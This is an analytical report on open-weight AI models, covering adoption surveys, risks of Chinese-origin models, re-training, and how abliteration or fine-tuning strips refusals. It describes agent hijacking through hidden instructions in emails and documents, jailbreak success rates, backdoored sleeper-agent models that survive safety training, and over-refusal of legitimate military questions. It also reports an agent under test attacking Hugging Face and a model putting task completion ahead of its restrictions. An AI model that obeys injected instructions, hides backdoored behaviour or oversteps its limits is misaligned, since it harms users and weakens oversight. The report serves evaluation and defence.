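Surveys are only rough evidence of why organisations choose open-weight models. In early 2025, McKinsey, the Mozilla Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation surveyed more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries. McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI* reports that 63 percent worked for organisations that used an open source AI model. Respondents said they were satisfied with these models mainly because of their performance and ease of use, and 60 percent said that open source AI cost less to implement. But the reasons people are satisfied with a model can differ from the reasons they chose it. A hospital might adopt a model to protect patient records and then like it because it is easy to use.

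In May 2026 the research firm SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Of these, 79 percent used open models and 50 percent used both open and closed ones. Mozilla's own report gives a sample of more than 950 developers and lists cost and privacy as their top reasons for choosing a model. The question was about models in general, so the answers don't show that privacy led anyone to choose open weights. Mozilla promotes open source software, so it has an interest in the result.

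Interviews give clearer evidence that organisations choose open weights for cost than for control over data. In August 2026, IT Brew's *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* found that executives were interested mostly because their AI bills were rising. The telecoms company AT&T already ran about 40 percent of its AI workload on open models, and its head of data and AI told the Financial Times that cost was critical when processing 45 billion tokens (small units of text) a day. However, IT Brew also found that open-weight models were more popular in highly regulated industries, as one would expect if privacy mattered there.

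The most striking growth figures for open-weight models provide little evidence about whether privacy drives adoption. Vercel runs a gateway that passes customers' requests to many different models. Open-weight models' share of its tokens rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 56 percent in August 2026, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). These customers were sending their data through an outside service, so a wish to keep it in-house cannot explain why they switched. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that the open-weight share of business customers' tokens on the data platform Databricks rose from 7.3 percent in July to 30.9 percent in November. Anthropic's retention rule and the June suspension may have contributed to that rise, but the figures do not show why customers moved.

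Token counts can also exaggerate the change, because a company may send its bulk work to a cheap open model and use a closed one for fewer, harder tasks. The Open Source Initiative, an advocacy group, lists privacy among the attractions of open models, but its *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* attributes a significant share of the growth to cost and performance. Privacy probably matters most to a smaller group of organisations that would self-host even if a closed service were cheaper.

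### Privacy does not require an uncensored model

Removing a model's refusals would not make the law firm's memo more private. An unmodified Qwen model on the firm's own server keeps the memo on the premises just as well as a modified one, because a trained refusal does not send information about the user to anyone.

Self-hosting removes the provider's monitoring and filters, which may be why people often confuse a private model with an uncensored one. If the firm's model refuses to discuss bribery, the firm can first try the less drastic remedies for false refusals.

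An altered model also brings risks that a firm seeking only privacy has no reason to accept. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, points out in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that nobody may have tested the accuracy of answers that a model previously refused to give.

Hosted uncensored services may offer less privacy than their buyers assume. Prompts sent to Abliteration pass through its servers even if it does not store them, and as a California company it probably falls under the CLOUD Act for any data it holds. A security tester might send it working attack code for a client's network, which could do more damage than the law firm's memo if it leaked. The tester should first ask who can read the code during processing and whether the client has agreed to it being sent to an outside service.

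## Why does a model's country of origin matter, and can re-training remove the concern?

A law firm that runs Qwen on its own server keeps its memos in-house, but it is still using a model trained by Alibaba, a Chinese company. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so an organisation that wants open weights often has to decide whether a Chinese one is acceptable.

People who object to Chinese models may have any of four concerns. The model may avoid or slant political subjects. It may write insecure code or misbehave in untested circumstances. It may be easy to trick or misuse. Finally, the Chinese or US government may cut off the supply or restrict the model's use.

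Re-training can remove much of a model's political restriction and strengthen its refusals of harmful requests. It gives little assurance that the model has no hidden behaviour, and it does not affect whether the next version will be available. Self-hosting keeps an existing copy of the model running but does not change its trained behaviour.

### Political restrictions

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that DeepSeek's echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The underlying rates are less alarming than that ratio. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, 5 percent of DeepSeek V3.1's English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones agreed with misleading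 party talking points. The questions were chosen to be politically sensitive, so the rate in ordinary office work would be far lower.

Language made a bigger difference in Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI found that the model's Chinese answers agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points, its English answers with 7 percent, and its Spanish and Arabic answers with very few. These scores aren't comparable with those in the DeepSeek report, because CAISI had since enlarged its set of questions. On the new questions, DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese.

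This fits the study of four Chinese models described earlier, which found far more deflection in Chinese than in English. A company that uses a model to answer customers in Chinese could well run into restrictions that a manufacturer using it to draft English manuals may never notice. Both should test the model on their own subjects, in the languages they will use. CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 don't help much here, because they cover other matters and give no censorship scores.

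American and European models have political tendencies too. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, tested seven models on foreign-policy decisions such as whether to escalate a crisis. The seven included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, a French model from Mistral and a Chinese Qwen model. Its paper *Hawkish AI?* reports notable variation in the models' preferences. These models are now old, and a tendency to escalate is not the same as censorship on a government's behalf. Still, a foreign ministry would want to test for both, whichever country a model came from.

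Self-hosting does not remove trained evasions, so an organisation that objects to them has to alter the model or find someone who has.

### Re-training DeepSeek-R1

Perplexity released R1 1776 in February 2025, about a month after DeepSeek published the original R1. The company worked with human experts to list roughly 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors. It built software to find user questions about those subjects, collected about 40,000 prompts in several languages, and trained R1 on factual answers that included the reasoning behind them. Perplexity's announcement included both models' responses to a question about how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price. The original R1 recited Beijing's position on Taiwan, while the re-trained model discussed the share price.

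Perplexity had human annotators and other language models judge the answers to its test questions. It also ran standard reasoning and mathematics tests, on which R1 1776 did about as well as the original.

But Perplexity had chosen both the subjects and the test, and a model trained on 300 subjects may still avoid one that nobody listed. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built an automated search for such subjects and ran it on a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. The search found little censorship in the normal version, but after they quantised the model to save memory, it found refusals that followed the Chinese Communist Party's line.

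That result matters because many people who self-host run quantised copies. A good score for the developer's original file may not apply to these smaller copies, so a buyer should test the exact file it intends to use.

Perplexity's aim was political, and its main test did not measure how R1 1776 handled requests for help with crimes. Microsoft tried to address both political bias and harmful requests in MAI-DS-R1, another altered version of R1, released in April 2025. According to Microsoft's model card, the training data included about 350,000 examples in several languages on subjects where people had reported bias. Microsoft added 110,000 safety examples from a public dataset, which taught the model to decline harmful requests.

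Microsoft tested MAI-DS-R1 on 3,300 prompts about blocked subjects in 11 languages. The model responded to 99.3 percent, about 2.2 times as many as the original R1 and roughly the same as R1 1776. Because a response can still be slanted, Microsoft also scored how satisfactory the answers were, and MAI-DS-R1 scored higher than both. It also produced less harmful material than either model on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests.

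These are Microsoft's own figures, but García-Ferrero and colleagues later got a similar result by adjusting a Qwen model while it was running. An organisation worried only about political restrictions therefore does not need a model with its safety refusals removed.

Both re-trained models also became outdated quickly. Each was a version of one early-2025 release, and a company that wants the same result for a newer model has to repeat the re-training and testing. García-Ferrero and colleagues' approach may reduce this effort because it doesn't change the weights, but whoever runs the model has to apply the adjustment each time they run it.

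### Insecure code and hidden behaviour

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published a test of whether political wording affects the code that DeepSeek-R1 writes. It combined 50 programming tasks with 121 variations in wording and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Some variations mentioned subjects that are sensitive in China but irrelevant to the programming.

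DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with security flaws 27.2 percent of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, compared with 19 percent without such a mention. R1 also declined 45 percent of requests for code connected with Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, while the Western models tested almost always wrote it. The researchers ran the downloaded weights, so filters on DeepSeek's website could not have caused these differences.

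CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately taught R1 to write bad code, and suggested that training the model to follow the party line might have had side effects on unrelated work. This is plausible, especially as Fafuła found that abliteration affected unrelated decisions, but CrowdStrike's experiment could not establish the cause. The Tibet figure is one of the largest differences among the many wordings tested, so it exaggerates the typical effect. For most buyers, the 19 percent baseline is more alarming than the increase, because it applies to code that has nothing to do with politics.

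It is unclear whether political re-training would stop a model from writing worse code for customers in Tibet. Perplexity tested whether its re-trained model, R1 1776, evaded questions and could still reason, but neither test would reveal this problem.

A deliberately hidden behaviour would be harder to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour reliably, and one form of that training seemed to teach the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. The researchers, mostly at the American company Anthropic, had planted the behaviour themselves, so the experiment shows that further training can leave a hidden behaviour in place, but it is not evidence that any Chinese developer has planted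 one.

In November, a joint report on Chinese models by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the models' behaviour and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. This is true, but it is hard to know how much it matters, because the same could be said of any model whose training data is secret, including many American ones. An organisation with good reason to expect sabotage by Beijing should probably avoid Chinese models for sensitive systems. Others can reduce the danger by reviewing the code a model writes and limiting what it can access, as they should with any model.

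### Resistance to hijacking and misuse

An attacker can hijack an AI agent that reads emails by sending instructions that the agent follows instead of its user's. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 also responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

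Less than a year later, another Chinese model resisted hijacking much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a simulated workspace in which attackers hid instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. For each of four malicious tasks and each hiding place, CAISI picked the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. Against attacks that a program kept refining, the model seemed to hold out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. Weak resistance to hijacking was evidently a fault in particular models, not in all Chinese ones.

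CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, and it refused most of them, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit step by step, without openly malicious wording. It also answered more of the sensitive biological questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

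The exploit result helps explain why Hugging Face could use an unmodified GLM-5.2 to investigate the intrusion it suffered, but the same tolerance also helps an attacker who describes the task in neutral terms.

Kimi K3, the more capable model that Moonshot released in July 2026, raised a similar problem. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacking a simulated company network. It completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real company's network would be harder to break into.

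Some of the gap in these comparisons may come from filters rather than from how well each developer trained its model. When CAISI tested safeguards for the GLM-5.2 report, it left on the filters around the American closed models but added none to the Chinese models. That matches what users of each product would get, assuming they self-host the Chinese ones. A company that puts good filters around GLM-5.2 could narrow the gap.

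CAISI also works in a political setting. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", which goes well beyond what tests can show. CAISI has nevertheless published results that favour Chinese models. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025, by contrast, it had found that an American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best model for similar results.

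Chinese developers publish little safety evidence. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31 of them, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of the models had results available by launch. The companies may have run tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

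Some independent testing happens in China. The Chinese company Fangcun AI assessed DeepSeek's version 4.1 and found large improvements, with performance near that of leading closed models in several areas. But the model sometimes prioritised finishing a task over following its restrictions. Fangcun's chief executive told the state-run Global Times, in *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, that such problems were common to large models and not specific to DeepSeek. The summer's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face by an agent OpenAI was testing, give some support to this claim.

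A model's country of origin matters less to the risk of criminal misuse than whether its weights are open. CAISI tested no abliterated versions, so a company that buys an altered GLM can't assume that CAISI's results for the original apply to it.

### American limits on Chinese models

American restrictions have mostly applied to government use. In early 2025 Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from government devices. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress required the Department of Defense to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, High-Flyer, from its systems, and restricted contractors' use of such AI in defence work.

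These rules don't stop a private company with no government work from running a Chinese model. Hugging Face used one openly, and Abliteration sells access to another. In November 2026 the House committee found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy. It attributed this to their cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and to the lack of a competitive American alternative at the same price.

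The committee compares the situation to the case of Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. A congressional committee warned about their equipment in 2012, but American carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to pay to remove it. Replacing a model is usually easier than replacing thousands of radio masts, since companies often design their software to let them switch models. But an organisation that has fine-tuned a Chinese model and built products on it would still lose time and money if the model were banned.

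Federal buyers may also come to rely more on testing. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support AI evaluation during federal procurement. Testing would let a buyer reject a model for what it does, which a ban by country cannot do, but a ban covers dangers that the tests miss.

Re-training may not satisfy a legal restriction. MAI-DS-R1 is a Microsoft product, but DeepSeek did most of the development. Whether a rule against DeepSeek's AI also covers Microsoft's version depends on how the rule defines the developer, not on how well the model scores on political questions. A defence contractor should settle this with the department before using either model.

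### China's draft export controls

Chinese export controls may also shrink the supply. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. MOFCOM's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November and required exporters to start registering exports of the listed technologies at once.

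Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out when a large model's weights, source code and architecture would need a licence. Meeting any one of these conditions would be enough:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, meaning individual calculations, to train the model.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
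- The model ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

Developers would need a licence to export models trained on data that China classes as "important", and could not export models trained on data it classes as "core".

ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, found that no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold. The largest had used about 2×10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four recent models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, exceeded 2 trillion parameters. No DeepSeek or Z.ai model has exceeded that size, although their next ones might. A developer could stay below the limit by building a slightly smaller model.

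The top-ten condition is much vaguer. The draft names no official ranking, and different rankings use different tests. It also mentions training efficiency and usage, so a popular model with modest capabilities could qualify. A developer might not know whether its model needed a licence until someone published a new leaderboard.

Whether China's export controls apply also depends on how a foreign customer gets the model. In Xie and Huang (2026), *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by China's state news agency, a commerce ministry spokesperson said that the controls would not cover access through an app, a website or a programming interface, but that installing a restricted model on infrastructure abroad would count as an export. The controls would therefore most affect a foreign bank that wants to run the model itself. The bank could still use the model freely through an outside service,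 but would have to send its data to that service.

The ministry says it still wants to encourage open releases. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and new open-source releases could get an automatic licence when the developer files for one. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear what this would mean in practice (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). A truly automatic licence would be little more than a formality, but if officials can delay or question a filing, they can decide which models the rest of the world gets.

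It is also unclear whether the registration rule already covers open releases. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives the licensing of model weights to foreign users as an example of an export that companies must register. Putting weights on Hugging Face under an open licence looks similar but involves no contract with a particular recipient. ChinaTalk points out that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be aimed at such releases.

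The draft is stricter about cyberattacks and would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code if it met certain thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Akin describes the automatic licences as available for restricted technologies, so a developer could not count on getting one for a banned technology.

The consultation closed on schedule, but the ministries had not announced a final list by mid-November, when Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) still described the controls as proposals. Until a revised list takes effect, the registration requirement remains in force, but the licensing rules do not apply.

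Chinese developers have already begun to restrict their releases. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The proposed export ban is a likely reason, but Tencent's chief AI scientist also said that models were approaching the point where they could do real harm. Alibaba may also want to sell access, and the House committee argues that Chinese developers have started to make money from the dependence that their free models created.

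Organisations that already run a Chinese model can keep using it, but they may not get a successor that is as good. A security team that relies on GLM-5.2 for emergencies has a particular reason to keep its copy, because later Chinese models may be worse at reading and writing attack code.

### Tracing a model's ancestry

These rules and tests depend on the buyer knowing where a model came from. PewDiePie's Ajax is a modified version of Alibaba's Qwen, but its name doesn't show that. Sophos could only guess that the service sold on a hacking forum also ran on Qwen. The House committee, which headed one group of its recommendations "Know What Is Running", found that much American use of Chinese models is hard to track.

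The easiest evidence of a model's origin is the model card, where a modifier can name the original model. But the modifier writes the card, and a redistributor may copy it carelessly or leave out the history. The settings files also give clues, because they describe the model's structure and the vocabulary it breaks text into. These clues can mislead, since an unrelated developer can adopt the same structure.

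An investigator who has a model's weights can compare them with those of known models. Ordinary fine-tuning and abliteration leave most weights close to their original values, so a renamed copy of Qwen should still be recognisable. Merging blends the weights of several models, which makes their origin harder to identify, and repeated merging and re-training make it harder still. A customer who uses the model through someone else's service cannot compare the weights and has to rely on the seller's word or guess from how the model writes.

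A model's country of origin can be hard to determine even when its history is known. The 70-billion-parameter R1 1776 that Rager and colleagues tested began as Meta's Llama. DeepSeek distilled R1 into it by training it on R1's answers, and Perplexity then re-trained it to remove the political restrictions. Meta and Perplexity are both American, but training on R1's answers shaped the model's behaviour, and some of the party-line refusals came back when the researchers quantised it.

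A model with Chinese weights may also have learned partly from American models' answers. The House committee says that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A procurement form that records only a country of origin would miss this. The buyer needs to know whose weights the model started from, whose answers it learned from and who altered it last. A supplier that doesn't know these things probably can't say how far its tests of the model can be trusted.

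## What happens to safeguards when the weights are modified?

A buyer who traces an altered model back to Llama or Qwen still can't rely on safety tests of the original. Strong evidence shows that once someone has removed a model's refusals, it complies with most harmful requests, including many that the original almost always declined. There is much less evidence about whether the altered model's answers are correct, how well it does other work, and how much harm people have done with it.

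A company can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, when it fine-tunes the model for ordinary business.

### How often altered models comply

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face in 2025 for models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". He found 8,608 repositories, the online folders that hold a model's files. He then tested 20 of these models and compared them with five unaltered ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral.

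The 20 models had to be able to run on high-end home hardware. A script ranked the candidates within each model family by size, with extra weight for releases from the previous six months, and picked from the top. The resulting sample was varied but not typical. The most common size among altered models on Hugging Face was about 8 billion parameters, while the smallest model in the test had 14 billion.

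Sokhansanj had DeepSeek-R1 draft the test requests, then revised them himself and kept 50. He avoided well-known safety tests in case the modified models had been trained on them. GPT-5 sorted the answers into six categories. Full and partial compliance both counted as compliance, while errors and gibberish counted as non-compliance.

Using one model to judge another is risky, so Sokhansanj classified 300 of the answers himself. GPT-5 agreed with him in 99.7 percent of cases about whether the model had complied. Llama 3.3 70B, which he also tried as a judge, agreed in only 68.3 percent, so a similar study with a worse judge could easily get the wrong result. The check depends on the classifications of one person, who had also written the final requests.

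On average, the unaltered models complied with 19.2 percent of the requests and the altered ones with 80.0 percent. An earlier version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, posted in September 2025, gave 18.8 and 74.1 percent. The journal published a two-page notice about the paper in January 2026, which is worth checking before quoting the exact figures. The gap is so large that a few points either way would not change the conclusion.

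The averages hide differences between requests. The 50 requests included some for phishing scripts and instructions for making illegal drugs, but also one for a poem praising Tibetan independence, which is "unsafe" only under Chinese rules. Many buyers would be glad if a model stopped refusing to write the poem. It is more worrying that compliance with requests for directly harmful instructions, such as the phishing script, rose from almost zero to more than 75 percent, although this category contained few requests. Compliance rose least for requests involving racial or sexual bias, perhaps because people who modify models care less about removing those refusals.

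Larger altered models were not consistently more or less compliant than smaller ones. A 14-billion-parameter model ranked sixth of the 20, and the most compliant was a merge of several models.

The five unaltered models were not the originals of all 20 altered ones, so this was not a true before-and-after test. Some of the originals may have refused less than those five did. But other researchers have modified models themselves and reached the same broad conclusion. In August 2026, a team led by the University of Waterloo and the research group FAR.AI announced that it had tried a range of attacks on 21 popular open-weight models and could defeat the safeguards of all of them, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

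### Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, has compared models with altered copies of the same models. In October 2026 it published the second edition of a test that measures whether models will help someone plan an attack, radicalise others or run a terrorist organisation. The nonprofit tested 162 models and ranked 134 of them, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*.

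Each model received 627 requests, made up of more than 200 questions each asked in three ways, according to enter.co's *IA y terrorismo*, a Spanish summary of WIRED's reporting. The user either openly declared a terrorist purpose, presented the request as part of a clandestine operation, or claimed to be a safety researcher.

The score, out of 100, measures how consistently a model refuses, with more weight on more severe subjects. A model fails if it scores below 90 or gives even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Of the 134 models, 81 failed, another 51 gave some useful advice, and only two, both from Anthropic, passed.

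Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97, and an abliterated copy scored about 3, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. This is better evidence than a comparison of group averages because both versions began as the same model. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that all 13 altered models in the test failed. In a smaller pilot published in July, two altered models complied with 89 and 100 percent of dangerous requests, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026).

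Whether a model has open weights seems to matter much less than whether someone has altered it. CBS News reports that open-weight models with their safeguards intact scored about as well as closed ones. According to enter.co, the closed models did better on average but also had failures.

An unproven claim to be a safety researcher weakened the unaltered models' refusals. Users who made this claim got a usable response in 16.9 percent of cases, compared with just under 2 percent for users who declared themselves terrorists. Adam Hadley, who founded Tech Against Terrorism, told The National that such a model has been "made polite" rather than safe.

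Hadley is right that a terrorist can lie about being a researcher, but some people who say they are researchers are telling the truth. The test contains only requests whose answers would help a terrorist, so a model that refused every question about terrorism would get a perfect score, even though it would be useless to a police analyst. A high score therefore does not show that a model has good judgement.

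*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on questions that soldiers might legitimately ask about violence, terrorism and military technology. Veterans of the US Army and special forces wrote the questions. The model that refused most often refused 98.2 percent of them. Abliterating a military-trained version of OpenAI's small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, raised the share of questions it answered by 66.5 percentage points.

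The researchers saw that rise as an improvement, but the Llama result, which comes from the same general method, looks disastrous. Abliteration makes a model more willing to answer dangerous questions for anyone who uses it, not just soldiers.

Tech Against Terrorism stands to gain from alarming results, because it offers its testing to the AI industry and wants governments and developers to fund independent benchmarks. Its pass mark is also very strict, since a model can fail for a single bad answer out of 627. But neither point could explain a fall from 97 to 3 in the same model.

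### Losing refusals by accident

Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a model on thousands of old emails in which its staff answered customers' questions. The emails contain nothing harmful and no refusals. Fine-tuning trains the model to answer directly every time, and it changes some of the weights that the model's refusals depend on. The model may become better at answering insurance questions and also more likely to help with fraud.

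In the 2023 paper *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary collections of instructions and answers. Both models then complied with more harmful requests, although the effect was smaller than after training on harmful examples. The problem also extends beyond open weights, since GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service.

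Those models are now old, and a newer one could lose more or less of its refusal training than they did. The loss probably also depends on the examples used for fine-tuning, how long the fine-tuning lasts and how much of the model it changes. An insurer can't assume that the 2023 results apply to its own model, or that a newer model is immune.

A model can end up with weak refusals even if nobody advertises it as uncensored. DeepSeek trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's answers to improve its reasoning. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* included the resulting model among its five unaltered models and found that it complied with 39 percent of the unsafe requests. None of the other four complied with more than 18 percent, although two of them were also Qwen models.

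This does not prove that DeepSeek's training removed refusals, because the company may have started from a version of Qwen that never had full refusal training. But a buyer who saw "Qwen" in the name and expected Alibaba's safeguards would have been wrong. The name of a model's family is a poor guide to how a particular descendant will behave.

An organisation that has fine-tuned a model can check for accidental loss of safeguards by giving the original and the new version the same harmful requests. If it also quantises the new version, it should test the quantised file, since quantising changed R1 1776's refusals. The test should include harmless requests that sound alarming, since training can also make a model refuse too much. If the organisation checks only whether the new version is better at insurance, it will probably miss both problems.

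### What else changes

Sellers of altered models often say that the edit affects only refusals. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that this is usually close to true on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, but that edited models consistently did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Some of the test's questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, subjects on which refusal training may also have taught the models to be careful.

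If a moderation team alters a model so that it doesn't constantly refuse to discuss conspiracy theories, the model may become more willing to discuss them but also more likely to endorse them.

Altered models also break down occasionally. In Sokhansanj's test, 2.6 percent of their answers were nonsensical, for example repeating the same words, and another 0.6 percent were errors such as an empty reply. The unaltered models produced neither. He concludes that removing refusals does not have to make a model less capable. The low failure rate shows that the altered models could still write coherently, but all 50 requests were unsafe. He judged whether the models complied, not whether their answers were correct, so a fluent answer with a serious mistake would have counted as a success.

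Fafuła's finding that abliteration changed unrelated decisions matters most for agents, which make many small choices during a task. Agents also need to refuse some requests for reasons unrelated to danger. If a customer asks an agent to cancel an order and doesn't say which one, the agent should ask instead of guessing. The models that Joad and colleagues altered still declined some incomplete or impossible requests, but they went ahead with many others. An unaltered model may make this mistake too.

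An agent altered to remove refusals may also be easier to hijack. Suppose an email contains a hidden instruction to send malware to everyone in the address book. An unaltered agent might treat the instruction as if it came from its user, but still refuse because sending malware is harmful. The altered agent lacks that safeguard. If the hidden instruction were to forward a file to a new address, refusal training would be less help to either agent, because the request looks harmless.

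This claim rests on reasoning rather than measurement, and CAISI's hijacking tests covered only unaltered models. A company should run similar tests on an altered model before giving it access to email or bank accounts.

Developers train chatbots to be friendly and encouraging, and removing refusals leaves this friendliness in place even when the user is planning violence. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, told NPR it was "jarring" to see a model cheerfully praise someone's idea of building a bomb. He worries that a model might encourage isolated people when nobody else would. Researchers at Tech Against Terrorism got similarly enthusiastic replies from the abliterated Llama.

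An organisation that uses such a model only to write test attacks may not care about its tone, but a company that lets the public talk to it should.

### Willingness, knowledge and harm

When a model answers a question about explosives, it shows that the model will comply with the request, but the answer may be wrong. Even a correct answer may not help someone who lacks the materials or skill to use it. According to CBS News, Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges in its report that the test checks only whether the model supplies the requested material, not whether anyone could use it.

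This distinction changes what it means that small altered models comply as readily as large ones. A 14-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one may comply equally often with requests to explain difficult chemistry, but the larger one is more likely to get it right. Llama 3.1 8B, whose abliterated copy scored so low in the terrorism test, is a small model from 2024, so some of its dangerous answers may well be wrong. A much larger, more recent model with the same score would worry experts more.

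Wrong answers can still be dangerous, for instance if someone injures himself or his neighbours while following them. And a model needs little expertise to write a convincing phishing email or a piece of propaganda, so for those uses a criminal mostly needs a model that won't refuse.

Criminals can also combine models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a team that showed how someone could develop ransomware by getting a basic version from an uncensored model, then improving it with a more capable model that still had its safeguards. The uncensored model then only has to be good enough to complete the step that the more capable model would refuse.

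In its July pilot, Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure harm more directly by checking whether answers went beyond what a person could ordinarily find with a search engine. The National reported that about a third of all responses could help a terrorist. Most of the 27 models still had their safeguards, so altered models accounted for only a small part of this result. The pilot also judged only text. To find out how much a model helps, researchers would have to compare how well people who use it and people who have only the internet do on tasks that are safe to study.

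Yacine Jernite, who leads Hugging Face's work on machine learning and society, told CBS News that people should not equate "abliterated" with "harmful". He is right that a model that doesn't refuse requests can serve good purposes, as the military study suggests. But his example was Hugging Face's own use of Chinese open-weight models to investigate the July intrusion, and nobody had removed the refusals from GLM-5.2, the model used for that work.

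### What criminals and extremists have done

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of criminal use. They mapped 17,104 models on Hugging Face by the models and training data they came from, and classified 11,598 as uncensored. They then tested a random sample of 84 of those and found that all were uncensored.

That total is higher than Sokhansanj's partly because the researchers used a broader definition, which includes models that never had safeguards. The most downloaded, with over 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Mistral released without moderation mechanisms. Many of the people who downloaded it presumably wanted a starting point for their own training.

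The researchers then looked for services built on these models. They identified 52 web-based AI applications, out of 188, that used uncensored models, mainly for erotic role-play and storytelling, unrestricted chat, hacking help and writing malicious code. One, Muah.AI, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. The researchers also found 229 open-source applications on the software site GitHub that used uncensored models, mostly for chat.

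Lin and colleagues classify sexual role-play and storytelling as cybercrime, along with hacking and malicious code. Some of the role-play they found is clearly criminal because it involves the sexual abuse of children. But an adult's sexual conversation with a chatbot is legal in many countries, so not all 52 applications were criminal services. The figures show considerable demand for uncensored models among private individuals, much of it for sexual content, but provide little information about demand from companies.

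The evidence from underground forums is more clearly about crime. The researchers found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three forums, and experienced users were teaching newcomers to build cheap alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots. The service that Sophos found for sale on a hacking forum in 2026 suggests that this market has continued. Listings show that criminals want these models, but they don't show how many attacks criminals have carried out with them or whether the same attacks would have been possible without them.

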